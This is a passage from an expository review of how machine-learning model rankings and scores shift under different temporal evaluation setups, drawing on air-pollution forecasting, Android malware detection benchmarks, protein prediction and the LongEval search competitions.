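Research on air pollution provides a more direct test of whether the ranking changes too. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, forecast PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, at one station in Elche, Spain. They compared XGBoost, a classical statistical model called SARIMA, and persistence, which predicts that pollution will stay at its latest level. They measured each model's skill as

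skill = 1 − model's error / persistence's error,

so a negative value means that the model did worse than persistence.

With one chronological split, XGBoost had a skill of 0.23 to 0.30 for forecasts one to seven days ahead. With rolling-origin validation, in which the cut-off date moved forward once a month from 2020 to 2023, XGBoost's skill for the next day fell to −0.19, while SARIMA's was 0.03. SARIMA did better than XGBoost at all seven horizons under this validation.

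The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the paper's title suggests. García Crespi and colleagues give no score for SARIMA on the single split, so their results don't show that XGBoost ever beat it. At short horizons, XGBoost did beat persistence on the single split and lose to it in the rolling evaluation. But the single split tested only 2023 and the rolling evaluation covered four years, so the difference could come from the years tested instead of the evaluation method.

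*Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (Monahan and da Silva, 2026) repeated the comparison at 425 European and 365 American stations, and removed that problem by having both methods forecast the same days in the last two years of each record. In one method, the models trained once, on the first 75% of the earlier data. In the other, they retrained every month. The best model differed between the methods on at least four of the seven horizons at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. The average tau between the two rankings was about 0.20 in Europe, which means that about 40% of pairs were ordered differently, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings.

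Monahan and da Silva also tested whether trivial choices would have the same effect. They moved the end of the training data by one or three months, or the monthly retraining date by 15 days. These changes gave a different winner at only 0.8% and 4.9% of European stations. The age of the training data wasn't the main reason for the larger effect, since the rankings disagreed nearly as much when the single training period ran right up to the test period. Monahan and da Silva don't identify what caused the rest of the effect.

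Many of these changes were between models that performed almost equally well. Each station's ranking at a given horizon is based on about 24 forecasts, one for each month. The models' accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and the rankings were more stable at those 83. With nine models instead of three, the best model changed at 60.2% of European stations, but the 15-day shift alone now changed it at 22.8%.

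The original result from Elche replicated poorly. With a more complete version of the station's data, XGBoost beat persistence at predicting the next day. When Monahan and da Silva filtered the data to resemble the original set, XGBoost lost to persistence again, but SARIMA didn't regain its clear lead. Reversals were common across the other stations, but a switch from XGBoost to persistence occurred at only 0.9% of the European ones.

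The choice of test days mattered almost as much as the choice between training once and retraining monthly. In an early version of the 15-day check, Monahan and da Silva moved the test days along with the retraining date. The two rankings then disagreed on about 36% of pairs, against about 12% when the test days stayed the same. Much of that difference may be chance, because there were so few forecasts per station, but an evaluator with only one chronological split could not detect it.

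## Frozen models scored on later data

A frozen model's scores on successive later periods (one row of Holzinger and Colletti's table) form an ageing curve, which shows how a single model's performance changes over time. Moving the cut-off date or retraining every month doesn't show this, because it changes the model as well as the test. If two models age at different rates, their curves can cross.

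Much of the evidence comes from malware detection. Malware authors rewrite their programs to escape detection, and harmless apps also change as Android develops, so a detector's training data quickly goes out of date.

### Malware detectors and the area under time

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained three published malware classifiers on the 2014 apps and scored them on the apps from each month of the next two years. ALG1 is a linear model whose inputs are facts about an app's code. ALG2 is a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) whose inputs describe which functions call which. DL is a neural network with the same inputs as ALG1.

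With only 10% malware, a classifier that calls every app harmless has an accuracy of 0.90. Malware researchers therefore prefer the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware and recall is the share of malware that the classifier flags. In cross-validation that ignored dates, ALG1 had an F1 of 0.91 and ALG2 of 0.83. On the two later years, they had 0.58 and 0.32.

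To summarise an ageing curve, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time, or AUT. If f₁ to f_N are the scores in N successive test periods, then

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

A classifier with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1. Over the 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.64 for DL, 0.58 for ALG1 and 0.32 for ALG2.

In the monthly curves, ALG1 was ahead of DL for the first few months, and DL was ahead after that. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that someone who can't retrain might use ALG1 at first and then switch to DL. They say ALG1 may have fallen behind because a linear model may depend heavily on a few features that soon become obsolete, but they didn't test this. The early lead could also be partly chance, because an average month has about 350 malicious apps, which gives recall alone a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03.

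Part of DL's advantage over ALG1 came from the share of malware in the training data. Raising that share from 10% to 25% increased ALG1's AUT to 0.62 and DL's to 0.65, which halved the gap.

### Two curves with the same area

An area under time is an average, so it can hide a crossing like any other average. Here are two invented ageing curves.

| Model | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 | AUT |
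|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

P is much better at first and much worse at the end, yet the two models have the same AUT. The result also depends on when the evaluation stops. Over the first three quarters, P's AUT is 0.79 and Q's is 0.65. If both trends held for a sixth quarter, Q would have the larger AUT.

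Which model to choose depends on how long it will stay in use. P is the better choice for a company that retrains every six months, and Q is better for one that installs a detector on devices it can't update. An AUT is useful for this choice only if its test period is about as long as the model will be in use.

### Twelve years of Android apps

Two newer benchmarks follow frozen detectors for much longer. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, which lacked data. It trained four types of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, and held back the last month of each of those years for the first test. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trained six types on 2013 alone and used 2014 for the first test. Both papers ran every model with five random seeds. The table gives mean F1 scores, and those for McNdroid include only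 models that use static features, such as the permissions an app requests.

| Benchmark | Model | First test | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA | LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.975 | 0.595 | 0.472 |
| LAMDA | Plain neural network | 0.972 | 0.566 | 0.476 |
| LAMDA | XGBoost | 0.971 | 0.558 | 0.428 |
| LAMDA | Linear model | 0.950 | 0.529 | 0.419 |
| McNdroid | LightGBM | 0.916 | 0.403 | 0.357 |
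| McNdroid | XGBoost | 0.915 | 0.394 | 0.315 |
| McNdroid | Plain neural network | 0.906 | 0.431 | 0.282 |
| McNdroid | Linear model | 0.900 | 0.439 | 0.333 |
| McNdroid | DetectBERT (transformer) | 0.896 | 0.421 | 0.348 |
| McNdroid | Vision-style transformer | 0.885 | 0.395 | 0.289 |

On LAMDA, every model lost at least half its score, but the ranking hardly changed. It was the same in 2016–17 as in the first test, and in 2018–25 only the top two models swapped places, 0.004 apart. Someone who chose LightGBM based on the early data would have badly overestimated how much malware it would catch, but would still have had one of the two best models.

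The McNdroid ranking was much less stable. Kendall's tau between the first test and 2018–25 is only 0.20, and for 2016–17 it is slightly below zero. The plain neural network went from third to second to last. However, all six models scored within about 0.03 of each other in the first test, so small changes in score could reorder them.

Kamol and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.24 for the 2018–25 scores in the table, far larger than the gaps between models. These standard deviations are hard to use for comparing models because they include the differences between easy and hard years, which affect all six models. We would need the yearly differences in loss, not just the averages and standard deviations, to tell whether LightGBM beat the neural network in every year or in only half of them.

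The clearest reversal of rankings in McNdroid is between ways of combining inputs. The benchmark includes each app's static features, its behavior when run in a test environment, and which of its functions call each other. Kamol and colleagues tried five ways of combining these inputs in LightGBM. On 2014 data, training a separate model on each type of input and then combining their outputs did best, with an F1 of 0.926. On 2018–25 data, that method was the worst of the five, at 0.319. Static features alone scored 0.357, and merging static features with function calls did best, at 0.480.

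Kamol and colleagues conclude that detectors lose less performance over time when they combine inputs, but their main comparison uses whichever combination scored best in each period. This weakens the conclusion, because a developer in 2014 couldn't have known which combination that would be, and the obvious choice would have done worse than not combining inputs.

### What F1 adds to the decline

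As with the physics and computer science papers, a change in the mix of cases can lower F1 by itself. In McNdroid, malware makes up 40% of the 2013 apps but only 1.4% of the 2024 apps. Suppose a detector always catches half of the malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps. If 400 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it catches 200 and raises 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.66. If only 14 are malicious, it catches 7 and raises about 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.45.

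LAMDA probably has the same problem. Haque and colleagues found sharp drops in F1 from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, with a partial recovery from 2019 to 2022. They also note that malware was scarce in 2017 and from 2023 to 2025, so some of the apparent ageing in those years may be due to the shortage of malware in the test set.

The detectors did get much worse, though. LightGBM missed about 2% of LAMDA's malware in the first test, 51% in 2016–17 and 64% in 2018–25. This miss rate doesn't depend on how much harmless software the test set contains.

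Changing the share of malware in the test set can also reverse a ranking, even when the test period stays the same. Pendlebury and colleagues trained ALG1 and ALG2 on 2014 data with 90% malware, then tested both on data from 2015 and 2016. ALG1 scored 0.45 and ALG2 scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious, but ALG2 led by 0.96 to 0.94 when 90% were.

Both newer benchmarks also report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious app gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike F1, ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the share of malware or on the risk score above which the detector flags an app. XGBoost's ROC-AUC on McNdroid fell from 0.982 in 2014 to 0.853 in 2018–25, while its F1 fell by about two-thirds. The model could still tell many malicious apps from harmless ones, so a better threshold might have recovered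 part of the lost F1.

Rankings by ROC-AUC aren't consistently more stable than rankings by F1. On McNdroid's static features, tau between the first and last periods is 0.60 by ROC-AUC and 0.20 by F1, and the two tree-based models took the top two places in all three periods. On LAMDA, F1 gives the more stable ranking, with a tau of 0.67 compared with 0 by ROC-AUC. These two benchmarks only weakly support the idea that models that do well on old data will also do well on later data.

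### How the training year changes the winner

An ageing curve also depends on when the model was trained. A method may look good because its training year happened to be informative, or because little changed in the year after, which Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) call "temporal luck" in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*. They trained five types of detector on one year of apps and computed the AUT over the next 12 months, then repeated this with later training years. The table shows their results on the Transcendent dataset. DREBIN is the method that Pendlebury and colleagues call ALG1.

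| Detector | Trained on 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| HCC (uses malware families) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| MalScan (function calls) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

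DREBIN ranked first for two training years, and DeepDrebin and MalScan for one each. MalScan was last for 2014 and 2015 but first for 2017, while DREBIN fell from first for 2016 to last for 2017. Tau between the 2014 and 2017 rankings is −0.5, which indicates a partial reversal. Some gaps are only 0.01 and could be chance, but DREBIN went from 0.24 ahead of MalScan to 0.19 behind it, a change far too large to be chance given thousands of malicious apps a year.

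These results suggest that the TESSERACT ranking of the two models may not hold for other training years. Pendlebury and colleagues used one training year, and the neural network beat the linear model over their test period. When Chow and colleagues used 2016 as the training year, the linear model beat a neural network with the same inputs by 0.27.

Chow and colleagues recommend averaging the AUT over several training years and reporting its standard deviation. HCC had the best average on Transcendent, although it didn't rank first in any of the four years. Its lead over DREBIN is 0.01, and the standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.06, so four training years are too few to tell which is better. Chow and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the yearly figures when the averages are close. Here, the mean alone would make MalScan look like a poor detector throughout.

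### Dates and sources

Wrong dates can make a frozen model's performance seem to decline more slowly than it does. Many malware datasets date an app by when its code was built, but it may reach users much later. Chow and colleagues trained the five detectors on apps from 2016 and tested them on apps from 2017 and 2018, dating the apps first by when they were built and then by when they were collected from app markets. Performance stayed steady with build dates, but with collection dates all five detectors did worse throughout 2017 and the first half of 2018.

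Where the apps come from can have an even larger effect. In another dataset, APIGraph, nearly all the harmless apps come from Google Play, while 82% of the malware comes from VirusShare, a malware archive. A detector trained on such data may learn to recognise the source instead of the malware. To test this, Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. Its F1 was 0.90 on test apps with the same sources and 0.08 on test apps with the sources swapped, so that the malware came from Google Play and the harmless apps from other markets.

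This offers another explanation for a result in LAMDA. Haque and colleagues repeated their experiment on APIGraph, where LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 and then levelled off at 0.68. They conclude that APIGraph contains less change over time. However, a detector that recognises where apps come from would also produce a flat curve as long as the sources stay different. The steady F1 on APIGraph is therefore weak evidence that malware detection itself was stable.

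Following the usual rules about dates doesn't solve these problems. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores differ between datasets even when researchers test on later apps with a realistic share of malware.

### Slowing the decline

Many services update their models, so frozen models show the worst case. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained every month on all the new apps, ALG1's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.82 and ALG2's from 0.32 to 0.68. Retraining on only the 1% of apps with the classifier's least certain predictions gave 0.71 and 0.46. For ALG1, labelling about 700 apps thus gave more than half the gain from labelling all 72,000. ALG1 stayed ahead at every level of retraining, but retraining on all the new apps shrank its lead from 0.26 to 0.14.

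Updating doesn't always keep a model's performance steady, as the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) also concludes. Kamol and colleagues compared two published updating methods on static features. The methods' F1 scores fell from 0.96 and 0.92 in 2014 to 0.71 and 0.21 in 2018–25. The early scores identified the better method but gave almost no indication of how much better it would be.

### A protein model that barely aged

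Some frozen models score almost as well on later data as on the original data. In *RegimeFormer*, Ma, Chai and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts how replacing one amino acid affects a protein. They compared its predictions with laboratory measurements using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks all the replacements in the measured order and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to that order. The mean correlation was 0.591 on the original data and 0.585 on measurements released after a cut-off date. The change of −0.006 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.007, so a large decline is unlikely.

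The model did much worse on unfamiliar proteins. It kept about 82% of its usual performance on proteins absent from the training data, 62% on new protein families, and 38% on proteins with little similarity to any it had learned from. It probably did about as well on later measurements as on earlier ones because the two sets were similar. The effect of a given replacement also doesn't change from year to year, and nobody redesigns proteins to defeat the model, the way malware authors change their code to evade detectors.

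Ma and colleagues tested only one model on the later data, so their result is evidence only about the level of the score. Campos Soto's frozen film recommenders also lost little accuracy in more than a year, and they are better evidence that a ranking of models can stay fairly stable too.

### Confidence and accuracy

Many systems use a model's confidence as well as its answers. A malware detector might block apps it flags with high confidence and send low-confidence cases to an analyst. This works only if the detector's confidence is lower when it is wrong, which an accuracy or F1 score doesn't measure.

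For example, suppose a detector makes four predictions and gets one wrong. We rank them from most to least confident and compute the error rate among the top one, the top two, the top three and all four. If the wrong prediction is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, with an average of 0.06. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, with an average of 0.52. The accuracy is 75% in both cases. The difference between a model's average and the lowest average possible at its accuracy measures how badly its confidence ranks its errors. That difference is 0 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

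In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) applied this measure to ten detectors and four versions of a method for rejecting doubtful predictions. They updated the detectors every month with up to 400 newly labelled apps and tested them over the 30 months to December 2024. The method with the highest F1 never had the most reliable confidence ranking, however many new labels were used. For most detectors, rejecting the least confident predictions lowered the F1 of the rest.

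Accuracy and confidence were separate problems in this experiment. Accuracy, measured by F1, declined for every method and every random seed despite the monthly updates. Herzog and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ovadia and others, who found that uncertainty estimates got worse as the data changed, even where accuracy was still acceptable.

The methods' ranking by confidence quality was more stable than their F1 scores. The ranking was largely the same on three other datasets, although F1 fell steeply over the months on the main dataset, only slightly on Transcendent, and not at all on the other two.

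Two models can also keep similar accuracy while giving different answers. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two linear models to infer air temperature from partly different sets of chemical sensors and tested them on a later period. Their errors were similar, and so was their calibration (how often the true temperature fell within the range each model gave), which remained acceptable for both. But the gap between their answers varied systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė is concerned with scientific measurement, where two instruments that disagree in this way can't both be measuring the same thing.

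Such a disagreement can also change how the models rank. If one model is more accurate on cold days and the other on warm days, a change in the share of warm days can reverse their order, as a change in the share of malware did for ALG1 and ALG2.

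## The same systems on successive test collections

Search-engine researchers have compared many more frozen systems over time than malware researchers have. Since 2023, teams in the yearly LongEval competition have built search systems, and the organisers have scored them on real searches from several later periods. In the 2025 web task, 44 systems kept nearly the same ranking over five months, although almost all of their scores fell and the top three finished in reverse order.

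### How LongEval works

Testing a search system offline requires documents, queries, and relevance labels that record which documents answer which query. For the web task, LongEval's organisers used data from the French search engine Qwant to build a new set of all three, called a snapshot, for each month.

The organisers infer relevance from clicks because nobody could label millions of pages by hand every month. A click model estimates a page's relevance from users' responses to it, correcting for their habit of looking at the top results first. These labels change with users' interests, but they also depend on which pages Qwant showed. Users can't click on a relevant page that Qwant left out, so a system that finds it gets no credit.

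*LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition. Teams received labelled data from June 2022 to February 2023, then ran the same system, without retraining, on each month from March to August 2023. The systems could search each month's new pages but couldn't learn from later clicks. The main metric was nDCG on the first ten results.

### The 2025 web task

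The table shows five of the 44 systems. BM25 is a standard formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. The boosted version also uses relevance labels from earlier months.

| System | March | May | August | Change, March to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run1 (team RACOON) | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | −33% |
| Boosted BM25 | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | −29% |
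| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | −22% |
| rr-ps (team 3DS2A) | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.337 | −16% |
| Plain BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | −10% |

Kendall's tau was 0.930 between the March and May rankings and 0.893 between the March and August rankings. The 44 systems form 946 pairs, so a tau of 0.893 means that only about 50 pairs were in a different order by August. But every system except the weakest scored lower in August than in March.

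The top system still changed twice, from Run1 in March to boosted BM25 in May and RISE in August. Between March and August, the order of those three systems reversed (tau = −1). The overall tau is high partly because the 44 systems' March scores range from 0.034 to 0.546, so most pairs were too far apart to swap places.

Chance probably does not explain the change at the top, where Run1 went from 0.059 ahead of RISE to 0.013 behind. The test months averaged more than 10,000 queries each. If a system's score on a single query has a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the gap between two systems is below 0.006, even if the two are scored on different queries.

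Someone who chose run1 in March because it had the highest score would have been only 0.013 below the best system in August. Expecting run1 to keep its March score would have been a larger error, since its score fell by 0.178.

The August winner also depends on how the evaluator averages over queries. Cancellieri and colleagues calculated standardised scores, which compare a system's result on each query with all the other systems' results on that query. By this measure, boosted BM25 came first in August and run1 came second.

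### Old relevance data and run1's fall

Run1's team, RACOON, made heavy use of past relevance data. Gaio, Mazzarotto and colleagues (2025) explain in *SEUPD2425-RACOON at LongEval* that when a query had occurred in an earlier month, their system could expand it with the 20 most frequent terms from up to eight pages that were relevant then. It could also move previously relevant pages up the list. Because the labels ended in February, the newest were one month old in March and six months old in August.

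The two BM25 systems show how quickly such data becomes less useful. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) give the formula for the boost in *Simplified Longitudinal Retrieval Experiments*. A page's BM25 score is multiplied by λ² if the page was relevant to the same query in an earlier month, and by (1 − λ)² if it was labelled irrelevant. With λ = 0.7, for example, these factors are 0.49 and 0.09, so the factor for a relevant page is more than five times that for an irrelevant one.

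The old labels raised the boosted system's score above plain BM25's by 0.247 in March, 0.205 in May and 0.120 in August. Plain BM25's score fell by only 0.028 over the five months, so the shrinking benefit of the labels accounts for about 80% of the boosted system's fall.

Two of RACOON's other entries provide a similar comparison. Run2 scored about 0.49 in March and run4 about 0.38, but both scored 0.385 in May and 0.320 in August. Gaio and colleagues describe a version of their method that uses labels only from the previous month. Teams had February's labels when they searched the March snapshot, but they did not have April's labels for the May snapshot or July's for the August snapshot. If run2 is that version and run4 is the same system without the labels, using them raised the score by about 0.11 in March and made no difference in May or August, when the previous month's labels were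 unavailable.

Run1's scores fit this explanation. Run1 lost 17% by May, while almost half of the systems improved slightly. From May to August it lost another 19%, less than RISE's 21%. All of its extra loss compared with RISE therefore came in the first two months, when its most recent information went out of date.

Other systems show the same pattern. Of the 12 with the largest falls by August, three are RACOON's and at least six more reused old labels. RISE, which comes next, relies on page titles, web addresses and expanded queries (Furlan, Gibellato and colleagues, 2025, *SEUPD@CLEF Team RISE at LongEval*). In the 2024 competition, the system with the largest fall was also a boosted BM25, as TH Köln's *Leveraging Prior Relevance Signals in Web Search* shows. About 32% of the June queries in that edition had appeared in the training data, but only 17% of the August queries had, so the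 boost applied to fewer searches.

Old relevance data probably explains most of the difference between run1's fall and RISE's, though not the 22% that even RISE lost. A working search engine collects new clicks every month, so its relevance data wouldn't become outdated in the same way. For such a service, the March ranking may be the better guide, even though it is older.

### Falls that leave the ranking alone

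Scores fell even more in the 2024 competition, but the ranking hardly changed. *Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Borkakoty and colleagues, 2024) compares 66 systems on Qwant data from June and August 2023. The systems' average nDCG dropped from 0.305 to 0.228, yet the correlation between the two rankings was 0.98. The same nine systems were the best in both months, although the June winner came fourth in August and the fifth-placed system came first. Those nine had scored within 0.006 of each other in June.

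The ranking held because the systems lost similar shares of their scores. In 62 of the 66 cases, the loss was between 22% and 28%. If A leads B at first, B overtakes A only if

share of its score that B keeps / share that A keeps > A's first score / B's first score.

Among those 62 systems, the share of its score that one system kept was at most 1.08 times the share another kept (0.78/0.72), so none could overtake a system that had started more than 8% ahead. In the 2025 task, run1 started 12% ahead of RISE, but RISE kept 78% of its score and run1 kept 67%, a ratio of 1.16, so RISE overtook run1.

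Similar losses also make it hard to say which systems are most robust, and much of their order by loss may be noise. Alkhalifa and colleagues ranked the systems by how little they lost and compared this with the ranking by score. The correlation was 0.07 for the June scores and −0.05 for the August scores, so good systems were about as likely as bad ones to keep their performance. The 2024 data contain only one drop per system, from June to August, so they can't show whether the same systems would hold up well again. In announcing the 2025 edition, Cancellieri and colleagues describe the result as a low correlation between rankings by drop, which suggests that those rankings didn't persist, but this can't be tested with a single drop per system.

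About 97% of the June pages and 56% of the June queries were also in the August data, and Alkhalifa and colleagues attribute the high correlation to this overlap. But the August set was much larger, and only 15% of its queries came from June.

The falling scores don't prove that the systems had become outdated. Plain BM25 learns nothing from past clicks, yet its score fell by 10% between March and August 2023, so August may have been a harder month. In the first LongEval competition, in 2023, scores rose on average over the test period.

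### Searches for scientific papers

Rankings were much less stable in the scientific search task that LongEval added in 2025. The data came from CORE, a search engine for open-access research papers. Teams trained their systems on data from mid-November to mid-December 2024, and the organisers scored them on 99 queries held back from that period and 492 queries from January 2025.

Tau between the two rankings was 0.500, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems changed order within roughly two months. With standardised scores it was 0.587. Two systems from the OpenWebSearch team were joint first in the earlier snapshot with 0.161, while three nearly identical BM25 systems from Academy Retrievals scored about 0.10. In January those three took the top places with about 0.29, and the earlier leaders scored 0.22. Most scores rose, the opposite of what happened in the web task.

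The first ranking is unreliable because it uses only 99 queries. If the gap between two systems varies from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average gap is 0.030 with 99 queries and 0.014 with January's 492. OpenWebSearch's early lead of 0.059 over Academy Retrievals is only about two standard errors, but its January deficit of 0.072 is more than five. The total swing of 0.131 is about four times its standard error, too large for the choice of queries alone to explain.

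Even if the true ranking never changed, tau between two limited samples would be below 1. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which describes an 899-question test for language models, reports that rankings of the top ten models based on a random half of the questions had an average tau of 0.89 with the full ranking. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of tabular models, notes that two finite benchmarks agree less with each other than either does with the true ranking. A tau of 0.500 between two samples therefore understates how well each one reflects the true ranking.

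The systems also had different information in the two periods. The OpenWebSearch team reused historical data and CORE's own search results, as *Team OpenWebSearch at LongEval* (Alexander, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) explains. Three of the team's other systems all scored 0.061 in the first snapshot, from November. In January, two of them scored 0.231 and the third 0.059. One of the two that improved boosts pages with old labels, and it probably improved because labels from an earlier snapshot were available in January but not in November. In the web task, old labels lost value as they aged, while here they seem to have become available only for the second test. Either change can reorder systems even if they match words or meanings as well as before.

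The 2026 scientific task gave a more stable result, at least for the seven systems compared in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (Wu and Yang, 2026). The three snapshots covered March to May, June to August and September to November 2025. Plain BM25 scored 0.270, 0.236 and 0.140. The best system, which also uses publication dates, scored 0.285, 0.267 and 0.180. All seven systems' scores fell by between 37% and 48% from the first snapshot to the third, but their order stayed the same throughout, apart from ties.

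This example shows a stable ranking with falling scores, but it is limited evidence about the field. Five of the seven systems came from one team and used the same full-text search, and the other two were the organisers' baselines. Wu and Yang report no significance tests. The best system's lead over BM25 also grew from 0.015 to 0.040, so the first snapshot gave a poor estimate of its later lead even though the order did not change.

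### Comparing systems with a reference

To help tell whether a system has aged or the searches have become harder, Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024), in *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections*, suggest running a simple reference system on the same data, usually BM25. Let S₁ and S₂ be a system's earlier and later scores, and P₁ and P₂ the reference system's. LongEval reports three measures of change:

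relative change = (S₁ − S₂)/S₁

delta relative improvement = (S₁ − P₁)/P₁ − (S₂ − P₂)/P₂

effect ratio = (S₂ − P₂)/(S₁ − P₁).

The first measure uses only the system's own scores, and a positive value means they fell. The second measures how much the system's percentage lead over the reference shrank. The third is the share of the lead in points that remains, so 1 means the lead is unchanged.

Run1 was 94% better than BM25 in March and 45% better in August, so its delta relative improvement is 0.94 − 0.45 = 0.49. Its absolute lead over BM25 shrank from 0.264 to 0.114, which gives an effect ratio of 0.114 / 0.264 = 0.43. The official values, 0.466 for delta relative improvement and 0.440 for effect ratio, differ slightly because they leave out queries for which BM25 found nothing.

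The measures can disagree because they define a stable lead differently. Two invented cases show how.

| Case | BM25 | System | Relative change | Delta relative improvement | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores halve | 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.60 to 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both lose 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.20 | 0.50 to 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.33 | 1 |

If a system scores twice as high as BM25 and both scores halve, it still scores twice as high, so delta relative improvement shows no change, while the effect ratio shows that half of the lead is gone. If both scores instead fall by 0.10, the lead in points stays the same but becomes a larger percentage of BM25's score.

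In the 2025 web task, the number of systems that improved between March and May depended on the measure. Almost half improved by relative change, but only three improved by delta relative improvement, because BM25's score had risen too.

The effect ratio is hard to interpret for systems that are close to the reference or worse than it. One system that scored almost the same as BM25 in March and clearly worse in August had an effect ratio of 24, because the formula divided by a gap close to zero. The three systems with ratios closest to 1 over the full period all scored far below BM25, so their performance was persistent only in that they stayed about as far behind.

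Definitions of delta relative improvement also vary, so readers need to check which one a paper uses. The official 2026 results follow the formula above and give Wu and Yang's best system a value of −0.230 by the third snapshot. In their own development tests, Wu and Yang instead subtract BM25's relative change from the system's. That definition would give −0.113 on the official scores.

None of these measures replaces the scores. A reference system helps explain a fall in scores, but someone choosing a search engine for August still needs to know that RISE scored 0.381 and run1 scored 0.368.

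### The case for trusting rankings

Before LongEval existed, image recognition research had already provided evidence that models' rankings tend to be more stable than their scores. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

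Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and others have since made the same argument about benchmarks in general. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) adds evidence from language tasks. Changing the mix of test examples, for instance towards harder ones, affected models' rankings less than their absolute performance.

However, Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the old conditions rather than sample later ones, and the models they tested had mostly learned from the same training images. By contrast, run1 and RISE used different kinds of information, and run1's information went out of date sooner. The argument for stable rankings is therefore most convincing for models that depend on similar information.

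*Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 search models on the same 203 programming questions, using software documentation and code first from October 2024 and then from October 2025. Between those dates, LangChain, the main software project in the collection, cut its documentation by 67%, and its share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%.

The ranking was more stable on some metrics than on others. For recall within the first 50 results, tau was 0.978, meaning that only one of the 91 pairs changed order. For a version of nDCG that rewards variety, tau was 0.846, although 12 of the 14 scores fell. For coverage, the share of the necessary facts that the first 20 results support, tau was only 0.692. The best model changed on the last two metrics, but both times the top two were versions of the same model and their scores differed by less than 0.01.

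This supports the view that rankings stay stable when only the documents change, but the result may not hold for new questions. A language model also judged which documents were relevant, so any bias it had probably affected both years alike.

Keller and colleagues found less stability when they ran five fixed systems on three collections that changed over time. The order of the systems appeared to vary on all three. On TREC-COVID, a set of scientific papers that grew rapidly during the pandemic, a combination of simple ranking formulas overtook two systems that use language models. On TripClick, a collection of medical papers, precision and nDCG rose as the collection grew, but bpref, a metric designed for incomplete relevance labels, fell. The number of labels for the same 1,175 queries also rose from 14,334 to 67,943, which makes scores from different periods hard to compare.

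These results are a reason not to rely on the LongEval web tasks alone, but few of the systems were clearly different in quality. On TREC-COVID and LongEval, only some of the differences from BM25 were statistically significant, and the first TREC-COVID round had only 30 queries. Five systems make only ten pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau by 0.2, compared with 0.002 in a ranking of 44 systems.

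## Live benchmarks of forecasting and language models

In a live benchmark, models predict events that haven't happened yet and are scored once the outcomes are known. LongEval comes close, but teams in its 2025 web task searched pages from 2023, so any language model they used may have been trained on later text. A forecast recorded before the event can't draw on the outcome, which rules out most temporal leakage, including kinds that nobody thought to check for.

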